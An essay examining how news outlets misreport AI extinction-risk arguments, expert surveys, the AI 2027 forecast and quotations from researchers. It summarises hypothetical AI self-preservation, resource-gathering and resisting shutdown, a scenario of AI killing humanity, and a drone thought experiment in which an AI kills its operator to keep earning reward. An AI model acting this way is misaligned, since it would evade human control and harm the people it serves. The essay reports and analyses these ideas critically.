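The main AI risk argument is conditional, and it does not depend on machines becoming evil. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote a version for general readers of Time. As Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, presents it, the argument has roughly five steps:

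1. Researchers may build AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research.
2. That AI could then design better AI, which might soon be far more intelligent than people.
3. Almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach for a system that preserves itself and gathers resources.
4. Nobody yet has a trustworthy plan for matching such a system's goals to human ones, or for controlling it.
5. If the goals conflict, the system could wipe people out as a side effect.

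Tegmark compares this to the West African black rhino, which humans drove to extinction without hating rhinos. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who similarly thought an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" was a more likely danger than a hostile one.

The argument fails if any of the main steps does. AI might stop improving before step 2, or researchers might solve the problem in step 4. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the second possibility the "alignment survival story" and doubt it, partly because they think AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. The argument is about future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They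 would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Not all the estimates refer to the same outcome. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. He included harm caused by people, organisations and nations as well as by the AI itself, so his figure should not be listed with estimates of the chance that AI will escape control and kill everyone.

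### The critics

Some critics reject the second step. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames a small group of companies for pursuing AI progress in an "eccentric way". He thinks AI innovation could continue without the doom if the companies changed their approach.

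Other critics think the argument distracts people from present harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers and policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. In a tweet reprinted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their data theft, energy use and biased systems.

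Tegmark replies that he supports more work on those harms, but that ignoring extinction because of them is like ignoring an approaching asteroid because of climate change. The comparison only works if the danger of extinction is real, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The critics' priorities look sensible if the chance of extinction is one in a million, but they are hard to defend if it is one in ten. Bender's accusation could be right in either case, since a company can use a real danger to draw attention away from its own conduct.

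### What short news stories leave out

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) included his probability but not the ten-year timeframe. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included both. Omitting the timeframe made Hubinger sound less alarmed than he is, because a 10% chance within a decade is a stronger claim than a 10% chance at some point.

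Other summaries leave out the probability. According to the summary for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". The word "could" is accurate whether they think the chance is one in a million or one in two.

News reports can also change the outcome an expert warns about. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) says in its summary that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could lose control of AI and still survive, so the title's "extinction" is a poor substitute for his words.

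News coverage of the argument also tends to attribute the danger to malice rather than badly specified goals. The podcast Lever Time advertised an interview with Tegmark as covering the "(small!) probability it becomes the Terminator", a killer robot from the films. Tegmark had written that if superintelligence drove humanity extinct, it would probably be because of its competence, not malice. Readers who think the argument requires a hateful machine can dismiss it by pointing out that software doesn't hate anyone.

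### The AI Impacts surveys

The question experts answered in a survey determines whether a headline about it needs an "if". Most headlines about experts' extinction estimates come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2022 it wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 replied (15%).

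The table combines results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) with the group's earlier figures. In the first question, "high-level machine intelligence" means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome | 2022: answers | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: answers | 2023: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
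| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence will exist | 559 | 5% (14%) | 2,704 | 5% (9%) |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% (14.4%) |

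AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of the last three questions to see how much the wording mattered, and it mattered a good deal. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the third question should be no higher than answers to the second, but they were higher. Grace (2022) suggested that this might just be because different people had answered. With the larger samples of 2023, a difference in means this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Naming a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine.

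A median of 5% means that, with the answers ranked from lowest to highest, the middle researcher gave a 5% chance of disaster. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out. The means are higher because a minority gave very high numbers. IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was about three times that.

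The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), kept the first question's condition. A headline based on the second question could fairly have left out the "if", because that question has no such condition. A Gizmodo picture caption understated the result by saying that "some researchers" gave extinction through loss of control at least a 10% chance, when at least half of those asked did.

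One error in the coverage started with the researchers. Grace and colleagues wrote in their summary that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. In the body of the paper, they wrote that up to 51.4% gave a chance "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because the highest median was exactly 10%, so at most half of respondents can have given a higher figure. IFLScience quoted the incorrect version, much as reporters repeat exaggerations from press releases.

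### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023, a claim spread that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made the claim in a popular talk, specifying extinction "from our inability to control AI". Tegmark repeated a version without those words in Time, and Futurism quoted him.

Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim to the 2022 question about loss of control, where 81 of the 162 answers were 10% or more. Harris's wording clearly matches this question. Tegmark could have meant a different one. He linked to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reports that 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. That question had 559 answers.

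Sundin calculated a response rate of 4% by dividing 162 by all 4,271 people invited. This is unfair, because AI Impacts put the question to only some of the respondents, chosen at random. The survey's response rate was 17%. With 162 answers, sampling error alone gives a margin of about eight percentage points either way. The result was similar in 2023, when 51.4% of 661 people answered the same question with a probability of at least 10%.

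The claim is roughly right about the people who answered that one question, but they are not "AI researchers" in general, and most of those invited did not reply. "Extinction" also leaves out the other outcome the question covered, in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Harris also used the question that produced the highest answers. The median for the more general question was half as high.

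People who repeated the estimate made further errors. Sundin reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in the *New York Times*, credited it to over 700 top academics, which is roughly the number who took the survey, not just those who answered this question. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 48% figure but also implies that all 738 respondents answered the question.

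BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* left the 10% out of its headline. The headline may understate how many researchers think extinction is possible. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, only 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Campaigners do not always exaggerate the figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to superintelligence, but it cites the lower figure from the 2023 survey, 38%, attributes it to "survey respondents" and states the condition attached to it.

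### The criticism and Grace's reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought that many had an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required him to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything. The question about extremely bad outcomes does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their median answers were similar.

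Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. More detail might not have lowered the answers, though, since the median doubled when AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction through loss of control.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival.

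Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She replied more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median was still 5%.

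This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result by replying more often. It does not rule out all bias, because 85% of the people invited never replied. It also supports another of Dietterich's objections, that most respondents had not analysed the risk carefully. If people who have hardly thought about a danger give the same median as everyone else, the 5% looks more like a general impression than a considered estimate.

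Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, and values them mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because some respondents wrote about other disasters.

Scientific American's headline makes a stronger claim than the article does. The subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased", and none of the critics showed that the answers were too high.

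### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

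The survey can't support that answer because respondents named only their main worry, and someone whose main worry is misinformation may also worry about extinction. Only 4.5% named bias, 4% privacy and 1.3% harm to the environment, but this doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about these. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted worries about aligning or controlling AI (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Together, the four categories cover at most about 10% of answers, and fewer if some answers fell into more than one.

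The result is compatible with AI Impacts' findings. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the top worry. News stories that use one survey to refute the other treat answers to different questions as if they conflicted.

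The two teams also disagree about the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which O'Donovan's team reports as 7.6% and Grace puts at 4%. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations. Of those invited, 7,595 people started the survey (7.6%) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). The 5.3% who finished is most comparable to the 14% who reached the end of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) added the caveat that the London team did its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

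O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive. The Pew Research Center found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed were more optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. They were judging only one route to such AI, so a reporter should not present their answer as a view that such AI is impossible.

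AI researchers are not necessarily experts on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. A story that cites "experts" could therefore be citing people who know little about the arguments for AI risk.

Opinion may have shifted recently. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their results does not measure how far opinion has moved.

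The estimates people cite are getting old. By October 2025, Grace had not yet published the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 AI models, but still used the answers of 1,321 researchers from 2023 as its human comparison.

Survey organisers can misreport their own experts too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after critics pointed out the difference.

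### Etzioni's poll

An earlier survey was misreported as more reassuring than it was. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to the danger, and supported his argument with a poll of AI researchers.

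In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that the poll had asked only when people would achieve superintelligence, not whether it was a threat. Etzioni called the answer chosen by 67.5% of respondents, "more than 25 years", "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that they were not worried. But Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about the risk, had chosen that answer himself. Etzioni's reasoning would also imply that people who expect the worst effects of climate change after 2050 don't think it is a threat.

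Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, but they overstated their own evidence a little. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

In his published response, Etzioni did not address the missing question. He apologised for quoting an anonymous insult to Bostrom and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Dafoe and Russell had complained that the media portrayed the danger as "spontaneous malevolent consciousness", when the real concern was a very capable system with badly specified objectives.

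### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that Tegmark describes as proposing a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Lever Time podcast said the institute had called for "an immediate pause on all AI experimentation". The podcast left out the six-month limit and greatly widened the scope. Under the actual proposal, a company could have kept selling GPT-4, experimenting with it and training smaller models.

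The institute had run into the same problem in 2015 with a much milder letter about research priorities for making AI beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and BBC News of turning the letter into a warning of doom. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said the popular press preferred the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over. But Popular Science overcorrected, and after Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, it added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

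Reporters had much less to cut from the extinction statement of May 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The whole text is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Improve the News' headline, *Tech CEOs, AI Experts Warn of Existential Risk*, is a fair one.

The statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how AI would cause extinction. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it was so short because the signatories didn't necessarily agree about what the threat might look like or how to stop it. A reporter who wanted these details had to ask individual signatories, and could have got different answers. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could have signed it, and so could someone who fears a superintelligence.

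*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* nevertheless mentions the statement right after claiming a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. The statement does not mention misaligned AI, and the people who chose to sign it are not a representative sample of the field.

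## Which AI researchers have said the news misstated them, and were they right?

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues had moved their forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. The forecasters replied that the reporters had misread their work. This dispute is easy to check, unlike most disputes about interviews, because the forecasts and the news stories are public.

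Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, summarised it in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the story, AI systems take over coding in early 2027, speed up AI research and become superintelligent by December. The story then splits into two endings. In the ending Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered more likely, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and manages to make its AI safe.

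At the end of December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model with later dates, and the news stories followed.

### What reporters wrote about *AI 2027*

Inc. strayed furthest from the scenario. Its story, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), began by wrongly stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Even in the scenario's bad ending, people survive until 2030, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors were not sure of that ending. Lifland told AXRP that when they wrote the scenario, many of them put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone close to 50%, though his own figure is lower.

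The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It described 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding and made clear that extinction was only one possible outcome. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and that he now expected "around 2030". But it also reported "about a three-year delay" and gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. Superintelligence arrives in 2027 in the scenario, so readers could equally conclude that the delay was seven years.

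The group replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of mistake:

1. Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 (the *Guardian*, Inc. and the *Daily Mirror*).
2. Comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the new one (the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*).
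3. Treating the dates on the new model's website, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view (the same four newspapers).

The first complaint is fair. The *Mirror* promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left", though *AI 2027* had acknowledged uncertainty several times.

### Mode and median

A forecast for an uncertain event spreads probability over many years, and there is more than one way to reduce it to a single date. The *mode* is the most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives the following chances for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that beats top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. She later revises them:

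| AGI arrives in | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% (2.5% a year) | 35% (3.5% a year) |
| Later or never | 20% | 20% |

In the first forecast, the mode, or most likely year for AGI to arrive, is 2027, though the forecaster gives that year only a 20% chance. She puts the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 at 45% and by the end of 2030 at 55%, so the median is 2030. In the revised forecast, the mode is 2028 and the median is 2032.

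Her forecast has moved by one year if we compare the modes and by two if we compare the medians. A reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will get five years, but three of those years are the gap between the mode and the median in her old forecast.

By default, the AI Futures Project's website showed a third figure, the date the model produces when every setting has its median value. This can differ a good deal from the median date. For example, suppose AI has to pass through two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so median settings give a total of four. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take seven years or more, so the median total is seven.

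Lifland's figures seem to show the same effect. He wrote that his median for AGI, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than the model's output. That puts the output, presumably the median of the model's simulations, around the middle of 2036. Yet with his median settings, the website apparently gave 2034 for superintelligence, a harder milestone than AGI.

### How a delay of two and a half years became seven

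Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its graph, his forecast moved about two and a half years later. The table starts with this comparison and shows one substitution at a time until the result matches the reported figure.

| Substitution | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
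| None: Kokotajlo's medians for AGI | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Use the scenario's year instead of his old median | mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Use Lifland's new median instead of Kokotajlo's | mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |
| Use superintelligence instead of AGI | mid-2027 | mid-2036 | 9 years |
| Use the website's date instead of Lifland's median | mid-2027 | mid-2034 | 7 years |

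Reporters probably took one date from the scenario and the other from the new website, which would produce these substitutions all at once. Both dates were real, but they were different statistics and did not represent the same person's view. Most of the excess comes from using Lifland's forecast, since he expects AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo does.

No like-for-like comparison gives a shift close to seven years. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years. The most likely year moved least. Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both him and Kokotajlo, and that he thought Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

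The authors were right that the seven-year figure was wrong, but the forecasts had moved later, as the newspapers reported. A reporter could accurately have written that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 within a year, because he still gave 2027 in January 2025. The *Independent* reported a three-year delay, which is close to that.

The third complaint is also weaker against the *Independent* than against Inc., which was not listed under it. Inc. reported that Kokotajlo himself now forecast superintelligence for 2034. The *Independent* attributed 2034 to the group's modelling and gave "around 2030" as Kokotajlo's prediction, though it didn't explain that the two dates referred to different milestones.

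The authors missed some errors. The *Independent* presented a quotation from Kokotajlo as his explanation of the December revision, but according to the authors' own record, he wrote those words in November 2025. The quotation begins with "Yep!", as if he were answering someone. The newspaper attached his answer to a different question, though this did little harm because his view had hardly changed in between.

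The *Independent*'s headline is more misleading. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, warned that AI could be "the last technology humanity ever builds" if people fail to make it safe. The headline left out that condition and connected his warning with the "doom timeline", though the story later reported that he disagrees with the timeline. The bullet-point summary kept his condition, so it could fit in a short version.

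Several outlets also described the revision as a new date for human extinction. The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) was "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". TechCentral.ie moved the deaths in the original scenario from 2030 to "the mid-2030s". The new model forecasts what AI will be able to do and gives no date for AI dominating humanity, as the *Independent* noted.

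### What the authors concede

The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame. It admits that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its website explained that the default dates used Lifland's settings, and a label beside the graphs named Lifland. He told AXRP that journalists had still attributed the dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

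The *Independent*'s story carries no correction notice. The group published another update in April 2026, so the January forecasts are no longer its latest.

The title must have contributed too. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team started writing, but it had slipped to 2028 by the time they published. Lifland explained that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

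Lifland thinks the name was one reason people focused on the date more than the authors had expected. They had included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem too confident about the outcome. They could have taken similar care over the year, since a reader who sees "2027" on the cover can reasonably take it as the prediction, even if the text is full of caveats.

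Their next essay, which AXRP calls "AI 2040", carries a similar risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the essay proposes slowing AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The year is a goal this time rather than a prediction, but a hurried reporter could easily write that the forecasters have moved their prediction again.

### Hinton's resignation and regrets

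Geoffrey Hinton's complaints about coverage in 2023 are harder to judge, partly because he later qualified them. He objected that Cade Metz's story in the *New York Times* implied he had left Google in order to criticise the company. Truth or Fiction reports that he soon added, "Maybe I over-reacted", and called his first tweet "just correcting a nuance".

Hinton gave a fuller account in an interview with Zhao (2025). He said he had always planned to retire at 75, his age when he left, and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May. Neither Metz's story nor Hinton's tweet had mentioned retirement. If that omission made Metz's explanation incomplete, it made Hinton's incomplete too, so the *Times* had little to correct.

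Hinton's complaint about the word "regret" is stronger. In an interview that the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted, he recalled that the *Times* reporter "tried very hard" to get him to express regrets. He eventually said "maybe I had slight regrets", and the press reported that he had regrets. He didn't think he had made any bad decisions in his research.

Reports of Hinton's regret became stronger as other outlets repeated them. The Verge, citing the *Times*, wrote that "a part of him" regrets his life's work, which fairly paraphrases a slight regret. Prakash (2023), in the Fortune story *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he regretted the work he had devoted his life to, without saying that only a part of him did. Fortune's headline also said he regretted it because it can be hard to stop "bad actors". Hinton had made that point about bad actors, but the quoted remark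 doesn't mention regret, so Fortune seems to have added the "because".

Without a recording of the *Times* interview, nobody can confirm that he said "maybe" and "slight". But his later statements fit that version much better than Fortune's:

- Five months after the *Times* story, he had "no regrets", according to University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.
- In December 2024 he denied any "guilty regret" but wished he had thought about safety earlier, as CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported.
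- A year later he said he did regret "a bit" that AI was coming faster than expected, according to Sun (2025), in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*.

Hinton seems to have held much the same view throughout. He doesn't think he did anything wrong, given what he knew at the time, but he dislikes how things have turned out. If a reporter asks only whether he has regrets, either "yes" or "no" will mislead. Readers who don't know that the *Times* reporter kept asking about regret will also assume that Hinton brought it up himself.

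Hinton also rejects the idea that one person could be responsible for AI. He told Sun's interviewer that the media love to attribute everything to one person, and that without him the field might have been "a week or two" behind. That estimate is probably too modest, but it suggests he would object to the premise of a headline about regretting his life's work, as well as its wording.

In the same month as the *Times* story, Hinton called a headline from the Canadian broadcaster CBC "dishonest". Its first sentence attributed to him the claim that AI could wipe out humans, and its second read, "In the meantime, there's money to be made". Hinton pointed out that a journalist had said the second sentence. The headline didn't explicitly attribute that sentence to him, but most readers would assume he had said both. He was right that the headline gave a false impression, though that does not prove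 anyone at the CBC intended it.

### Words added to Bender's quotation

Critics of AI hype have complained too. In May 2024 a BBC reporter interviewed the linguist Emily Bender about people who ask chatbots for recipes. In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) says she told the reporter that a chatbot only produces likely sequences of words, and described how someone might instead build a recipe program around structured data about ingredients.

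The BBC article had Bender "concede" that "more sophisticated AI" might help to create recipes in the future. It then quoted her as saying this would take a "well-defined research question [to give the AI]". Bender had meant a question for the scientist or engineer building the program, but the words added in brackets made it a question for the AI.

She was right about the brackets. An editor's insertion should clarify what the speaker meant, but this one changed her meaning in favour of the view she was arguing against.

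Her objection to "concede" is partly about terminology. She refuses to call these systems AI, but many reporters would use the term for the recipe program she described, and she had said such a program could be built. Still, "concede" made it sound as if she were retreating from her criticism of chatbots, when by her account she was explaining an alternative to them.

Bender credited the article with conveying her point about the theft of people's work. She didn't know whether the reporter or an editor had added the words, and she posted a screenshot in case the BBC changed the text. Her post mentions no reply from the BBC, so only her side of the interview is known.

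### Two essays in Slate

In 2016 Stuart Russell could rely on a published record instead of anyone's memory, because Quanta Magazine had run the interview in question, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, in 2015. Asked how machines should deal with differences in human values, he called this "an intrinsic problem" and said, "You could say machines should err on the side of doing nothing" where values conflict. He then added, "That might be difficult."

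A year later, Elkus (2016) criticised Russell in the Slate essay *How to Be Good* for ignoring the question of whose values machines should follow. After pointing out that values differ between cultures, the essay continued, "Not to fear, Russell counters", and began its quotation from the interview at "[M]achines should err". It left out "You could say" and replaced "That might be difficult" with an ellipsis.

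Elkus clearly distorted the quotation. Russell had raised a possibility and doubted it, but Elkus presented it as Russell's reassurance. Elkus also left out Russell's opening statement that differences in values are an intrinsic problem, which contradicts the charge that Russell ignored them. The bracket and ellipsis showed that Elkus had cut something, but readers could not tell that the cuts had changed Russell's position.

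In *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a rebuttal published by the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) rightly complained that Elkus had taken the interview out of context. But Conn also exaggerated by accusing Elkus of suggesting that Russell had no right to work on the problem. In a longer extract on a blog by Currier (2016), Elkus asks what gives scientists like Russell "the right to determine how the machine encodes and develops human values", which is different from objecting to their doing research.

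The rebuttal also attacked Michael Chorost's Slate essay, which argued that an AI would have to feel and want things before it could threaten humanity. The blogger SelfAwarePatterns (2016), in *Let artificial intelligence evolve?*, was in "complete agreement" with the early parts of the essay. Conn replied that a program can pursue a goal without feelings, much as Microsoft Office marks spelling mistakes without caring about spelling. Conn has a good point, but this is a disagreement about AI and does not show that Chorost misquoted anyone, so only Elkus's essay belongs in a count of misstated experts.

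Elkus's essay was opinion rather than news. Opinion writers can be as critical as they like, but readers still expect them to quote fairly. Two days later, Slate published an interview with Russell by a different writer, and Conn thought it explained Russell's concerns reasonably well. The interview probably helped Russell more than a short correction would have.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, the lawyer and blogger Matt Scherer took a milder view. He agreed that Elkus had quoted Russell out of context, but he thought the essay made good points about who gets to choose a machine's values. He suspected the two men disagreed less than Elkus believed.

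Russell has since tried to prevent one kind of distortion. He told the journalist Danny Fortson that he refuses interviews until the outlet agrees not to illustrate the story with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic, since Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones that hunt people down.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

Sometimes the expert makes the mistake and the reporter repeats it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. The host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published an account of his talk that quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation", referring to an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In this account, the drone "killed the operator" for getting in its way and, after the trainers penalised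 that, destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

Many outlets reported the story, including Vice, which ran it under the headline *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. The Air Force then denied running such a simulation. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

An Air Force spokesperson also suggested that Hamilton's comments had been taken out of context. If the society quoted him correctly, that excuse is unconvincing, because context would not turn "we were training it" into a hypothetical. Even if the reporters quoted him accurately, Hamilton could still mark the story as wrong in a source-accuracy survey.

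The story became more alarming as it spread. Hamilton's talk had presented a thought experiment as a simulated test, and a tweet shared hundreds of times made it look like a real attack. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the tweet as saying that the Air Force trained a drone that "then started attacking the human operators". Its text did not mention a simulation, although an attached screenshot did.

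A similar confusion can arise when AI companies stage tests in which a real model acts in an invented situation. A reporter has to say that the situation was artificial, or readers may think someone was in danger, and that the model really did what the company describes, or they may think the company made up the behaviour. Hamilton's story was weaker evidence than such a test, because no drone or AI model had done anything.

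Vice handled the correction fairly well. On the evening of 1 June it put quotation marks around "killed" and stressed that nobody had died. It added the Air Force's denial just before one in the morning and Hamilton's admission at half past seven. It gave the time and reason for each of the three updates, whereas many news sites change their text without telling readers. But the page's URL still describes a drone that kills its operator.

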